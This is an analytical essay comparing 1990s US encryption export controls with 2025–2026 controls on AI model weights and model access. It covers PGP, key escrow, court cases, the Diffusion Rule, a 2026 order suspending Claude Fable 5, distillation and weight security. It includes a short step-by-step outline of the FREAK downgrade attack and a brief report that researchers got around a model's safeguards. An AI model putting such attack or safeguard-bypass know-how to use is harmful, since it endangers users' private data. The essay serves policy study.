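In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. The deal let companies get quick export approval for products that used approved algorithms with keys of up to 40 bits. The State Department usually refused licences for longer keys, although it let some banks and American-controlled subsidiaries have software that used DES.

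American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, so they had to decide whether to make two versions of each product. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made separate foreign versions with weaker encryption or none. Many smaller companies couldn't afford two versions and sold the weak one at home as well.

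No law limited the encryption that Americans could use at home, but the export rules partly had that effect. Diffie and Landau think the government came to value this effect at least as much as the effect abroad. They weren't neutral, since Diffie had helped invent public-key cryptography and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with many foreign customers. But the commercial pressure they describe to sell one version everywhere is easy to believe, because selling a stronger version at home would also have shown foreign customers that theirs was inferior.

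### The case against the author of PGP

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. Zimmermann said he would share the program only with other Americans, but copies quickly spread around the world.

In 1993 US Customs began investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported PGP. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, note that the investigation began two months before the government announced its own encryption plan, and suggest, without direct evidence, that officials may have wanted PGP out of the way. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

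MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book. The typeface made it easy to scan the code back into a computer file, and the government didn't try to stop publication. So an exporter could send the program abroad on paper but might go to prison for sending it on a disk.

The State Department drew this distinction when Phil Karn, an engineer, asked in 1994 about exporting the textbook *Applied Cryptography*. The book needed no licence, but officials classified a disk with the same source code as a munition. Readers abroad had already bought more than 1,500 copies of the book. Anyone who could type or use a scanner could turn the printed code into working software, so restricting the disk did little to keep that software from foreign buyers.

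### Key escrow

The Clinton administration hoped to allow strong encryption while keeping the ability to read encrypted communications. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. In an arrangement called key escrow, government agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key and release it to investigators who had a court order.

Nearly all the written comments the government received opposed the plan, but it adopted the chip as a voluntary standard in February 1994. Few customers wanted the chip, and that May Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that could let people use its encryption while shutting the government out.

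Officials then proposed that private companies hold the keys, and began to call the idea "key recovery". To persuade companies to take part, Vice President Al Gore offered in October 1996 to let them export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery. Each licence would last six months, and a company that made too little progress could lose it. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on the idea, and more than fifty eventually joined.

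The plan also needed foreign governments to cooperate, because a French or Japanese company was unlikely to buy software that American investigators could unlock. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow in 1997. The European Commission rejected it that October, arguing that it would discourage people from doing business online. In September 1998, two months after the foundation publicly broke a 56-bit key, the administration dropped the requirement and let companies export 56-bit products after a single review.

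### From the Munitions List to free export

By then the Commerce Department was in charge. President Clinton had moved commercial encryption off the Munitions List in November 1996, and the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS) put the change into effect that December with *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). The bureau received State Department staff along with its new duties. Clinton's order also gave the Justice Department a say in encryption policy and excluded these products from the usual rules on foreign availability.

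The United States also wanted other countries to tighten their rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement originally exempted encryption software that was in the public domain or on general sale, whatever its key length. American rules were stricter, so some foreign companies could freely export mass-market programs that their American competitors couldn't.

In December 1998 the Wassenaar members agreed to limit the exemption for mass-market products to keys of up to 64 bits. Under the new conditions, reproduced in *The Wassenaar Arrangement and Encryption Exports* (Shehadeh 1999), the public had to be able to buy the product without restriction and install it without much help, and its encryption had to be hard for users to change. Diffie and Landau call the agreement a coup for the Clinton administration. But each member still made its own licensing decisions, and Denmark, for one, had never had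 such controls.

European governments soon moved to loosen encryption controls instead. Reports about Echelon, an American-led system for intercepting satellite and other communications, convinced many Europeans that the United States was spying on their companies, which made strong encryption look like protection against an ally. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end encryption controls among its members and several close partners.

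The United States had already given up most of its own controls. On 16 September 1999 Gore announced that key length would no longer decide whether a company could export a product. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), published that January, allowed the following:

- Companies could sell encryption of any strength to non-government customers in most countries after a technical review. They could usually ship 30 days after applying.
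- They could also sell retail products, meaning widely available ones that needed little support, to governments.
- Programmers could publish open-source encryption code online if they told the bureau where it was.

In October 2000 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2000) removed the 30-day wait and most of the limits on government customers for encryption exports to the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia.

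### Foreign products and free copies

Opponents of the controls argued that foreign companies were already selling encryption that American companies couldn't export. In June 1993 an American software industry group counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 in December 1997. Britain made 139 of them and Germany 104. At least 167 of the 805 used algorithms stronger than DES.

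These numbers show that strong encryption was available abroad, but they count a program with a dozen users the same as one with millions. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets. It also found that some foreign products were less secure than their labels suggested, although customers often couldn't tell. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey.

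The survey's example of the German company Brokat is better evidence of commercial harm. Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than exported American browsers had, and within about four years it held half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than 10% of its revenue, so the controls cost American companies sales of much more than encryption. But banks cared about security far more than most people did, and ordinary Europeans kept using American browsers.

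George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* describes the 1999 survey as "arguably leading to changes" in the controls. Gore's announcement came three months later, which is consistent with that claim, but companies had been making the same argument for six years.

Free copying had a limited immediate effect. Several of Jarvis and Martin's interviewees said PGP was too hard for most people to use. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, recalled that the agency worried much more about large companies than about criminals and hobbyists, whom it expected to write their own encryption programs and make mistakes it could exploit.

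Open-source software became a more serious problem later in the decade. The government could stop an American company from including strong encryption in an operating system. But if the source code was public, a programmer in Finland could add the encryption and share the result, and there was no single manufacturer to which officials could refuse a licence. In its *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, the Bureau of Export Administration acknowledged that proprietary encryption was easier to control than open-source encryption.

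### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 over its refusal to let him publish an encryption program online. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. The judge also found that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because they made people get official permission before speaking. After the Commerce Department took over the licensing, the judge reached the same conclusion about its rules.

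A panel of appeal judges agreed, two to one, in May 1999. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadlines and didn't have to defend a refusal in court. The dissenting judge thought the rules were aimed at what the code could do, and argued that most people use encryption code to protect their messages and hardly anyone uses it to express ideas.

Other courts were less sympathetic. Karn lost in Washington in 1996, when a judge declined to question the president's judgment on foreign policy. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his website, lost in Ohio in 1998. An appeal court ruled in his favour in April 2000, after the government had lifted most of the controls, but it said national security might justify some regulation of code.

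Bernstein's victory was still in force when Gore made his announcement. Two weeks later the appeal court withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could hear the case, but the government issued the new export rules before they heard it. In February 2000 the government told Bernstein that he could publish. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the old rules were constitutional, which Diffie and Landau think suited the government very well. The litigation seems a likely reason why the January 2000 rule treated published source code generously. It is a weaker explanation for the decision to free commercial products from control, since they were mostly not at issue in court.

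### Industry and the failure of escrow

In a study from Royal Holloway, University of London, Jarvis and Martin investigated what ended the key escrow policy. They approached 55 people and interviewed 11 in early 2021, including former officials, company lobbyists and privacy campaigners. Most interviewees gave the main credit to industry's argument that foreigners wouldn't buy American products with escrowed keys.

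Bruce McConnell, who had helped lead the government's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". He said the policy papers he sent to senior officials had never mentioned the court cases as important. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed and credited the court rulings and public anger about privacy. Baker thought industry and privacy groups were powerful because they worked together. He also recalled that nobody had closely checked industry's claim about foreign customers.

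Eleven people remembering events from more than twenty years earlier can't settle the question, and some of them had reason to exaggerate their own side's influence. McConnell's account is probably the most valuable, because he was in the government and describing its defeat. The study also contradicts a popular story about Blaze. The flaw he found may have been the "final death blow" to the Clipper chip, as Kehl and colleagues call it, but the government was still promoting other forms of escrow three years later.

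Jarvis and Martin date the end of key escrow to late 1997, so their findings don't directly explain why the government freed exports in 2000, but the two decisions were connected. Escrow would have let companies sell strong encryption while the government could still read the messages. Once it was gone, officials had to choose between allowing those sales and losing customers to foreign suppliers. William Reinsch, the Commerce official who had defended the supercomputer limits, told the researchers it was better for foreigners to buy American products than Israeli, Russian or French ones "that we didn't know anything about".

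Congress added to the pressure. By 1999 a bill to free most encryption exports had 258 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, well over half its members but short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto. All five committees responsible for the bill had approved some version, although two had made it much more restrictive. Diffie and Landau think the administration gave in so that it could write the new rules itself. They add that Gore was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley.

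Industry lobbying seems to best explain when the United States relaxed its controls, and foreign products made the lobbyists' case convincing. Even without lobbying, the controls would probably have failed eventually because people could copy encryption software freely. As open-source software spread, the rules would have increasingly restricted American companies while doing less to keep strong encryption from anyone else.

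### What the controls delayed

The controls may still have achieved much of their purpose. Kehl and colleagues quote the lawyer Michael Froomkin, who wrote in 1996 that a major goal of American policy was to keep strong mass-market cryptography from becoming widely available abroad. To meet that goal, the policy only had to keep strong cryptography out of the software that most people used, even if some foreigners could still get it elsewhere.

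Diffie and Landau, who opposed the export controls on encryption, conclude that they succeeded for 40 of their 50 years. That probably gives the controls too much credit, because few civilians wanted encryption for most of that time. The 1990s are a better test because demand was growing fast. DES had been public since 1977, but American companies couldn't freely export it in ordinary software until 1998. If these companies would otherwise have put strong encryption in mid-1990s web browsers, the controls delayed it for most foreign users by about five years.

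They could do this because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and a few American companies made most of the popular software. The government could refuse Microsoft a licence even though knowledge of encryption methods such as DES was widespread.

The same controls did much less to stop a determined user. A terrorist could download PGP, and a foreign army could hire cryptographers. Dorothy Denning, who advised the FBI and supported the Clipper chip, recalled that the bureau had little trouble with encryption at the time. That may have been because the controls were working or because few criminals bothered with encryption.

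In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a research group, predicted that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. This is a forecast with a wide range, so it shouldn't carry much weight. The delay also left people who used the weak versions with less protection from thieves, which is harder to measure in dollars.

The NSA found other ways to read encrypted messages. A 2010 British document, leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013, said the NSA had spent the past decade on an "aggressive, multi-pronged effort" to break common internet encryption. Its methods included getting weaknesses inserted into commercial products. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the agency may have invested more in such methods because it had lost the public argument. The timing is consistent with this, but the documents they cite don't give a motive.

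### The FREAK and Logjam attacks

Some of the weak encryption stayed in use long after the controls ended. In the 1990s an American web server had to communicate with both domestic browsers and weaker export versions, so programmers gave it an export mode. After 2000 hardly anyone needed that mode, but many servers and devices still supported it.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that took advantage of this. It worked roughly as follows:

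1. An attacker on the same network as a phone intercepted its first message to a website and changed it to request export-grade encryption.
2. The website replied with a 512-bit public key, and a flaw in the phone's browser made it accept the key.
3. The attacker broke the key and could then read passwords and other private data.

Public keys have to be much longer than the secret keys discussed above, because an attacker can break a public key by factoring a large number instead of trying every possibility. Diffie and Landau put the public-key equivalent of a 64-bit secret key at about 650 bits. By 2015 an attacker could break a 512-bit public key within hours. FREAK affected Apple and Android devices and at least hundreds of thousands of websites.

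Two months later researchers announced Logjam, an attack that forced a similar switch to export-grade keys. It used a weakness in TLS, the standard that protects web connections. Nobody knows whether criminals or intelligence agencies had found either weakness first. Both attacks worked on Americans as well as foreigners, fifteen years after the government had stopped requiring exported software to use weak encryption.

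Critics of compulsory location checks on AI chips fear that the checks would create similar lasting security flaws. The comparison is imperfect, because export-grade encryption was weak by design, while a location check doesn't have to weaken a chip's other protections. But FREAK is a good reason to plan how to remove such a feature before requiring companies to install it.

### What remains controlled

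The United States still lists encryption as a controlled technology, but most products qualify for exceptions that date from 2000. BIS has simplified the paperwork since then and kept the basic structure. Under the October 2000 rules, exporters still needed a licence for three main kinds of sale:

- specialised tools for breaking encryption
- products that didn't count as retail, such as high-end network equipment, if the customer was a government outside the favoured countries
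- sales to countries under American sanctions, such as Iran and North Korea

The government rarely refused a licence by then. In fiscal 2000 it processed 1,094 applications for encryption products, of which it approved 842, refused 9 and returned 243 without a decision, according to the Bureau of Export Administration. The technical reviews may have been more useful to the government than the refusals, because companies had to explain how their products worked before selling them abroad.

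After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor the rest of Congress supported the idea, and Gregg dropped it within weeks.

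## Model weights and access to models

A model's weights are as easy to copy as an encryption program, but much harder to produce. One programmer wrote PGP, while a leading AI developer may need tens of thousands of chips for months of training. Most American developers of the best models then keep the weights secret. A foreign government or company can still get at such a model's abilities in four ways:

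- The developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them.
- Somebody steals the weights from the developer or from a data centre that stores them.
- A customer pays to use the model over the internet, sending requests and receiving answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers.
- A rival collects many of the model's answers and trains its own model on them, which is distillation.

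American export rules don't cover published information, so they don't apply to published weights. Thieves will ignore licensing rules, but such rules can make lawful holders guard their weights better. Whether paid access to a model counts as an export is disputed, and a rule can affect distillation only by limiting that access.

Export licensing fits more naturally when an American company wants to copy its secret weights to a data centre abroad, for example to one in Malaysia so that nearby customers get faster answers. BIS's first control on weights dealt mainly with such transfers.

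### The weight control in the Diffusion Rule

BIS created that control in January 2025, in the same AI Diffusion Rule that capped most countries' chip imports. BIS argued that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) explains that the control covered closed models (those whose weights have not been published) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 30,000 H200s running at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed would reach that threshold in a little over three months.

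Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), sending such weights to any other country required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from those countries could keep weights in most of the world without an individual licence if the building and its computers met security standards. An American company could therefore have kept its model's weights in a secure data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could rarely have obtained them.

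The control also covered weights that foreign companies had produced on American-controlled chips. A French developer that trained a large enough model in Paris on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to a Brazilian customer. European governments had rejected a similar American claim of authority over gas turbines in 1982.

But the French developer could have published the weights for everyone without asking for permission. In the 1990s an exporter could likewise send PGP's source code abroad in a book but not on a disk. The exemption for published weights was probably a smaller gap than it seems, because a company that publishes its best model is giving away its own product.

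BIS also let the threshold rise with the best published model. A closed model was exempt if its training had used fewer operations than it would take to match that published model. For example, if somebody published a model whose abilities took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to reach, closed models trained with fewer operations would no longer be controlled. Officials had raised the supercomputer limits by hand, often years late, but this limit would have risen automatically as better models became available to download.

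The fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have become less effective over time, though. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ by December 2026. A developer could then have trained a model with that ability while staying well below the threshold.

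No company ever had to comply with the weight control. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the control in November 2026. There is therefore no record of licences or violations by which to judge how well it would have worked.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department's next attempt to control AI models was a private letter to one company. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few approved organisations for defending computer systems.

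In a letter received on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

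Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. The earlier Diffusion Rule was less strict, since it exempted foreigners who were permanent employees of companies from the United States and its 18 partners.

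Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order at a House hearing in July. He explained that the government had made its own assessment of the danger if the model spread (S&P Global, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both this account and Anthropic's.

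Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and that no developer could make its safeguards perfect. It said new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process for doing so.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, matched the reported results in the company's own tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. If it is right, the order did little to keep that ability from foreign attackers. The argument is much weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

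On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Talks with the company had "yielded significant progress", according to a second letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the whole order on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models. The company also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

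The order may have done more to influence other developers than to protect any secret. Ten days before the first letter, President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't take part. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

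The Clinton administration had also used export licences to get cooperation that no law required. In 1996 it let companies sell 56-bit encryption abroad if they promised to work on key recovery.

The shutdown also affected people the government had no complaint against. CEPA argues that it hurt people who defend computer systems and angered Europeans, while Chinese competitors gained ground. The shutdown lasted only 18 days, so any long-term commercial damage would be hard to separate from the effects of ordinary competition.

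### Whether using a model counts as an export

Mayer Brown explains that the letter relied on two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second power was an odd basis for the order because the order also covered Canadians and Norwegians.

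On 18 June, a bipartisan group of four House members wrote to the department to ask about its legal reasoning (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether officials had followed the legal requirements for consultation and public notice on emerging technologies, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. Kessler later said that private letters of the kind BIS issues don't need other departments' approval. This explains how BIS normally issues them, but doesn't fully answer the members' question about emerging technologies.

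More basically, using a model over the internet may not count as an export at all. BIS's opinions on cloud services had long treated remote use of software as outside its rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to AI. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone isn't a release. Fable customers see the model's answers but never its weights or code.

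The government could reply that distillation lets customers extract a model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with reverse engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code with a lot of effort, but the deemed-export rule still exempts object code. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the current rules, though distillation may be much easier than reverse engineering.

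Another theory is that some of a model's individual answers are controlled technology, because they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. Rozenshtein thinks the theory could arguably cover instructions for cyberattacks. It would justify restricting them, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if the company couldn't filter those answers out.

Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so controlling them alone would have affected mainly the company's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. The department's legal claim was strong for the weights but doubtful for access to the model, which was what Anthropic was selling.

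In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. Its supporters evidently thought BIS needed it. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the department's authority. The customer also argued that the law protects the model and its answers as informational material, much as Daniel Bernstein had argued that source code was speech.

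### How far open-weight models trail

A control on weights is useful only while the secret models are better than those anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on 3 December using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores old and new models on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

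| Open-weight model | Score | Closed model that got there first | Days behind when published | Days behind on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 | 93 |
| Ergo (Amazon, United States) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 | 177 |

The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag depends partly on when one measures it, because it grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

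The lag also depends on the test. On a different Artificial Analysis index in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

Open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that lag at six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

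Some of these figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have already seen, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it will handle new work. In most of this evidence, the lag is three to ten months, depending on the task.

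Even if a control kept all closed weights out of China, Chinese companies could still use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which by Raschka's measure is about three months behind the best public closed model. If they could instead steal each new model on the day of its release, they would not be behind. The control therefore delays them by at most about three months in general ability, and perhaps six or seven in hacking.

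The control could delay rivals for longer if a developer had much better models that it hadn't released. If a developer finishes a model three months before selling it, and open-weight models match it three months after that, a thief who takes the weights on the day the model is finished gains a six-month lead over open-weight models. Stolen weights also lose their value as open-weight models catch up, so a rival would have to keep stealing to stay at the frontier.

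A lag of a few months can still help people who defend computer systems. Britain's AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. AISI also warns that nobody can reverse the publication of a dangerous model. In October Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

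Stopping American companies from publishing weights would do little to limit access to capable models while the best open-weight model is Chinese. If Washington had barred Amazon from publishing Ergo, anyone could still have downloaded Kimi, which was almost three months ahead of it. A ban would have more effect if Anthropic or OpenAI planned to publish its best model. The White House's voluntary review doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

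### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models. By late 2026 American companies were making distillation harder, and Chinese developers expected this to slow their own progress.

The answers are cheap to buy. Suppose a rival wants 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each, or 10 billion tokens in total. Willison's price comparison implies that Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so the answers would cost about $200,000, plus a smaller amount for the questions. If the rival spreads the work over 1,000 accounts and 100 days, each account asks 100 questions a day, which is normal for a business customer.

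A provider can look for accounts with suspicious patterns of similar questions, require proof of identity and close accounts that break its terms. But a Chinese developer can buy access through a reseller in another country, just as it can rent chips through one. Stricter checks also burden honest customers, who far outnumber those trying to distill its models.

A rival that uses distillation still needs chips. It must already have a fairly capable model, and it needs computing power to train that model on the original model's answers. It can't collect those answers until it has access to the original, so it will normally stay somewhat behind. The observed lag of a few months for Chinese developers is consistent with this, but they also have able researchers and their own methods, so the lag alone is not enough to determine how much they owe to distillation.

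BIS chose not to restrict paid access to models in the Diffusion Rule. It said it would limit access through approved data centres abroad only if it placed equivalent limits on computers in the United States. The June order went much further and would have stopped a foreign laboratory from openly buying Fable's answers, though it would have been less effective against one that used an American front company.

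### Guarding weights against theft

The Diffusion Rule set detailed security standards for weights at approved data centres and other foreign sites that relied on its exceptions. Operators had to store the weights on dedicated machines, vet staff and watch for employees who might steal the weights. They also had to limit how fast data could leave through every connection with access to the weights.

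The limit on transfer speed relies on the file being large. A thief with a fast connection could copy a 3-terabyte model in under an hour. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying it would take nearly a year, and by then a better model would probably be publicly available to download.

BIS required extra protection for any connection fast enough to leak the weights within six months. For a 3-terabyte file, that is about 190 kilobytes a second. A service that sends 400 characters a second to each of 500 users exceeds this, so a speed limit alone can't protect a popular model. BIS therefore allowed these connections to carry only narrow functions, such as answering questions, and required operators to secure them against attempts to extract the weights.

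These standards were due to apply from January 2026, but BIS had abandoned the rule by then. They also would not have covered most of the developers' own data centres in the United States, where a thief might well look first. An export licence requirement adds little protection there, because stealing the weights is presumably already illegal and one more offence is unlikely to deter a thief.

Developers have their own reasons to guard their weights, since a competitor with a copy could sell the same service without paying for the training. But a company may spend only enough on security to protect its profits, while a government also cares about what a foreign army could do with the model. That difference is a good argument for domestic security standards, which don't require export law.

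### How weights compare with encryption

| | Encryption in the 1990s | Closed model weights in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a copy | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Foreign substitutes | At least 805 products by 1999 | Open-weight models about three months behind |
| Secrecy | Strong methods were public | Developers keep the best weights secret |
| Cost of making one | Within one programmer's reach | Tens of thousands of chips for months |
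| Hardware to run it | An ordinary computer | Dozens of advanced chips for the largest models |
| Useful life | Decades for a strong method | Months at the frontier |
| What a foreign customer receives | The program itself | Answers |

Running a large model's weights takes a modest amount of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte each, they would need the memory of 22 H200s, or three eight-chip servers. That requirement would stop most hobbyists and many criminals, though they could rent the chips. It would hardly stop the Chinese government, since China already has vastly more chips than that. Serving millions of people takes far more chips, so chip controls limit how widely a rival can use stolen or published weights, but they can't stop it from running a few copies.

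Supporters of weight controls can also argue that the controls would prevent little trade. In the 1990s, Microsoft couldn't sell strong encryption to a foreign customer without handing over the program, but Anthropic can sell a foreign customer the use of Fable and keep the weights. Requiring a licence to export the weights would therefore affect almost none of its sales, and the company wants to keep them secret anyway. Jet engine makers likewise had no wish to sell their methods for casting blades. But a thief could use stolen weights at once, whereas someone who stole the casting methods would still face years of failed castings.

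Critics who think AI controls repeat the encryption controls of the 1990s have a better case against restrictions on access to models. The encryption controls mainly left ordinary foreigners with weak software. The NSA was content with that, but the American government now wants foreigners to use American AI. Restricting access mostly affects these ordinary customers, while the determined users it is meant to stop can turn to open-weight models or front companies.

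Customers who lose access to an American model also have alternatives. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Opus 5.5, and a company that downloads its weights doesn't have to worry about Washington cutting off access. Brokat took about four years to establish itself among European banks, but an AI customer can often switch much faster by sending the same questions to a different provider.
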